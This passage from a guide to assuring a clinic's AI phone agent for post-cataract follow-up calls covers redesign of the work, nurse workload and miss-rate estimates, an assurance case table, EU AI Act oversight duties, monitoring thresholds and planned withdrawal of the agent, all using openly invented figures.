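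Burnout is harder to draw because it has no single moment to put in the middle. The clinic could choose one, such as "a nurse exceeds her limit of worrying calls for a third week". The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but it tells the manager when to act, before anyone is ill.

### Redesign before training

Some controls depend on a person's attention every time, and others don't. If the agent transfers every call that mentions pain, it does so on a busy Friday as well as in a quiet week. A poster that tells nurses to read carefully works only on those who are not too tired to follow it. The clinic should therefore rank its options in this order:

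1. Remove the hazard. Nurses ring every patient who has sight in only one eye.
2. Redesign the work. The agent transfers calls that mention pain, and nurses have time to read the riskiest summaries.
3. Add alerts about particular calls, for example when the agent was unsure what the patient said.
4. Train nurses and warn them about over-reliance.

The clinic still needs the last two, but it shouldn't use them to justify leaving out the first two. Redesign can also create new hazards, because transferring more calls gives nurses more worrying calls to handle.

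The nursing time can be estimated, again with invented figures. Suppose the changes raise nurses' weekly calls from 80 to 140. At ten minutes each, these calls take about 23 hours. Nurses then spend four minutes on each of the 100 riskiest summaries, which takes nearly seven hours. They also spend two hours ringing 12 of the other patients, chosen at random, for practice and as a rest from harder calls. The total is 32 hours a week, eight more than the 24 under the original plan but 35 fewer than the 67 needed without the agent.

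Suppose the changes also halve the number of wrong marks to 26 a year, and 20 of these are among the summaries that nurses read closely. If nurses question 75% of those, they catch 15, leaving 11 missed patients a year instead of 29. The random calls hardly change this number, since they reach fewer than one in twelve of the remaining patients.

To judge whether 11 is acceptable, the clinic has to compare it with the number of problems missed without the agent. The clinic expects about 520 patients a year with a problem. Without the agent, nurses who catch 85% of problems on the phone would miss 78 of them. With the agent, 11 of these patients never reach a nurse, and the nurses can still miss problems among the other 509. The total missed would be the same as before if nurses caught about 87% of the problems in the calls they still make. The agent therefore makes patients safer only if nurses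 improve from 85% to more than about 87%, perhaps because they have more time for each call or because the summary draws their attention to a symptom.

### The clinic's assurance case

A short version of the case could begin like this:

- Claim: the clinic's use of the agent does not create an unacceptable risk of physical, psychological or organisational harm.
- Context: the agent makes 400 calls a week after routine cataract surgery, using the version tested in the pilot. Six nurses have 32 hours a week for this work. Nurses ring patients who have sight in only one eye or who can't hold a phone conversation in English.
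- Argument: the clinic has removed or reduced each hazard on its shortlist, starting with changes to the work. It has set a separate limit for each remaining harm, and nurses and patients helped to set the limits. It will withdraw the agent if the results pass certain thresholds.

The evidence belongs in the same table as the strongest doubt about it. All the results are invented.

| What the clinic has to show | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
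|---|---|---|
| Nurses and agent together miss no more problems than nurses did alone | In a pilot with 240 patients, whom nurses also rang, they missed none of six problems | Six problems are too few, and the nurses' own calls may have missed some |
| Nurses catch the agent's mistakes | They questioned 45 of 60 planted wrong marks | Real mistakes may be harder to spot |
| Nurses understand a call when they take it over | They answered 27 of 30 questions correctly when the tester froze a simulated call | They took one call at a time |
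| Nurses can work without the agent | They got 85% of simulated cases right | They took the test before the agent started |
| The work does not make nurses ill | Average burnout had not risen after three months | One nurse had left |
| The agent works equally well for every group of patients | The supplier found similar error rates for six accents | The recordings came from volunteers who were not ill |

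The doubt about the pilot is the most serious. If nurses and agent together really missed 39% of problems, they would still have about a 5% chance of catching six out of six. To rule out a miss rate above 15%, which is what nurses miss on their own, the clinic would need at least 19 problems without a miss. With one problem in every 40 patients, that would take about 760 patients.

The clinic can get that evidence in under eight weeks if nurses also ring 100 of the agent's patients each week until they have reached 760. The calls would take about 17 hours a week. The medical director could therefore approve the agent for a limited period, on condition that the extra calls continue, and decide again afterwards. If the calls reveal even one missed problem, the clinic needs a larger sample before it can make the same claim.

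She should involve the nurses' representative and the local sight-loss charity in the decision by showing them the table and asking which doubts they can accept. The clinic should keep any written objection in the case. A nurse might accept 11 missed patients a year but refuse to take the blame for them. The clinic could meet that objection by promising not to discipline any nurse for missing a mistake in a summary she had no time to read under the rota.

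### What European regulators ask

If the clinic were in the European Union, it might also need this evidence for legal reasons. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

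Awareness of automation bias is weak evidence of effective oversight. Clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable, yet a supplier could put a warning on every summary and argue that nurses now know about the problem. The share of planted mistakes that nurses catch would be much better evidence, even though Article 14 does not explicitly require it.

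An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, so it would probably apply to the agent if it were a medical device. A medical device generally counts as high-risk under the Act only if an outside body has to assess it. In the UK, Dora was in the lowest-risk class of medical device in 2023, so some agents of this kind may not face the stricter rules.

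The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more specific about skills. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA places human-AI teaming at its own level, between AI that only assists people and more autonomous AI. It asks applicants to assess the risk that users will lose skills and to reduce it through training. This was guidance rather than law, and EASA has been developing it further, so applicants should use the latest version. The request is a good model for health care, and the clinic could use its skill tests to meet it. But training is a limited remedy if people no longer get to use the skill on the job, so the clinic should also leave some routine calls to its nurses.

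### Monitoring, and when to withdraw the agent

The evidence in the case describes the first few months, so the clinic needs to know when it no longer holds and who must act when that happens. The figures in this table are invented too.

| Indicator | Baseline | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong marks that nurses question | 45 of 60 | Fewer than 39 of 60 in twelve weeks | Head of nursing | Cut the number of summaries per shift. Withdraw the agent if the next twelve weeks are no better |
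| Patients marked "no concern" who turn out to have a problem | About 3 a quarter | 6 in a quarter, or any loss of sight | Medical director | Replay the calls. After any loss of sight, withdraw the agent until the clinic has found the cause |
| Missed problems by accent, in recorded calls | 1 in 10 for each group | 2 in 10 for any group | Clinic manager | Nurses ring that group |
| Nurses' scores without the agent | 85% | 75% | Head of nursing | Add practice calls. Below 65%, return routine calls to nurses |
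| Average burnout score | 40 | 45 | Head of nursing | Change the work within two weeks |
| Patients upset by a call | 10% | 15% in a month | Complaints officer | Get the supplier to change the wording, and offer a nurse sooner |
| Hours of nurses' time available within a day of a failure | 67 | 60 | Clinic manager | Find more standby nurses, and give the agent no new patients until then |
| Changes to the agent's software | The version tested in the pilot | Any change to how it sorts or summarises calls | Clinic manager | Run the recorded calls again before using the new version |

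Thresholds need to be chosen as carefully as the tests. If nurses still question 75% of planted marks, the number they question will fall below the threshold of 39 out of 60 by chance in about 3% of twelve-week periods. If the true rate has fallen to 55%, the number will be below 39 more than nine times in ten. A threshold of 30 would cause almost no false alarms, but would usually miss the same fall.

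The second row depends on the hospital reporting these patients, because the clinic won't otherwise hear about most of them. Until the hospital agrees to do this, the clinic can learn very little from a quarter with no cases, and the medical director should not count it as a good result.

Withdrawing the agent also carries risks. If the clinic switches it off without enough nurses, some patients will get no call at all. The rota provides 32 of the 67 nursing hours needed, and former nurses on standby have to supply the other 35. The clinic could withdraw the agent in stages, first by having nurses ring the patients most at risk, then by having them check a larger share of the agent's calls, and finally by switching it off. After a loss of sight, it should switch the agent off immediately. It should also decide in advance what would let the agent return, such as a corrected version that passes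 the recorded calls. Otherwise, it may bring the agent back because of the pressure of work.

### How cases fail

Probably the most common weak point is using the sentence "a nurse reviews every summary", which only describes a control, as evidence that the control works. An assessor should ask how many wrong marks nurses stop, how long they have for each summary and what happens when they disagree. A similar problem came up in the workshops on Dora. Clinicians can intervene before Dora receives its list of patients, but have less opportunity afterwards, when it may be phoning 80 people at once. The statement "a clinician can intervene" would be true, but would give little reassurance about a call already in progress.

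An assurance case is also weaker if all its evidence comes from the launch. In the 2023 assurance case, Dora used custom software to pick out symptoms from what patients said. Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026), who studied real calls after cataract surgery, describe the current Dora as powered by a large language model. In calls with earlier versions, patients gave short, delayed answers to questions about their wellbeing. They may tell a new version more or less than they told the old one, so the 94% from the earlier study may no longer hold. The clinic could give each piece of evidence an expiry date, such as twelve months or the next major update, whichever comes first.

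A case can also have good thresholds that nobody acts on. Suppose nurses question only 36 of 60 planted marks. The head of nursing wants to cut the number of summaries per shift, but the clinic manager controls the rota and asks her to wait for another quarter's results. The next quarter they question 35, and he points out that the figure has hardly changed. The head of nursing is responsible for the indicator but has no authority to make the change, much like a nurse who may review a mark but can't book an appointment.

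The clinic can prevent this by making action the default. If nobody has changed the work two weeks after a result passes its threshold, the agent's share of calls halves automatically, and only the medical director can reverse the cut, by giving written reasons. The head of nursing then no longer has to argue for stopping, because the manager must justify carrying on.
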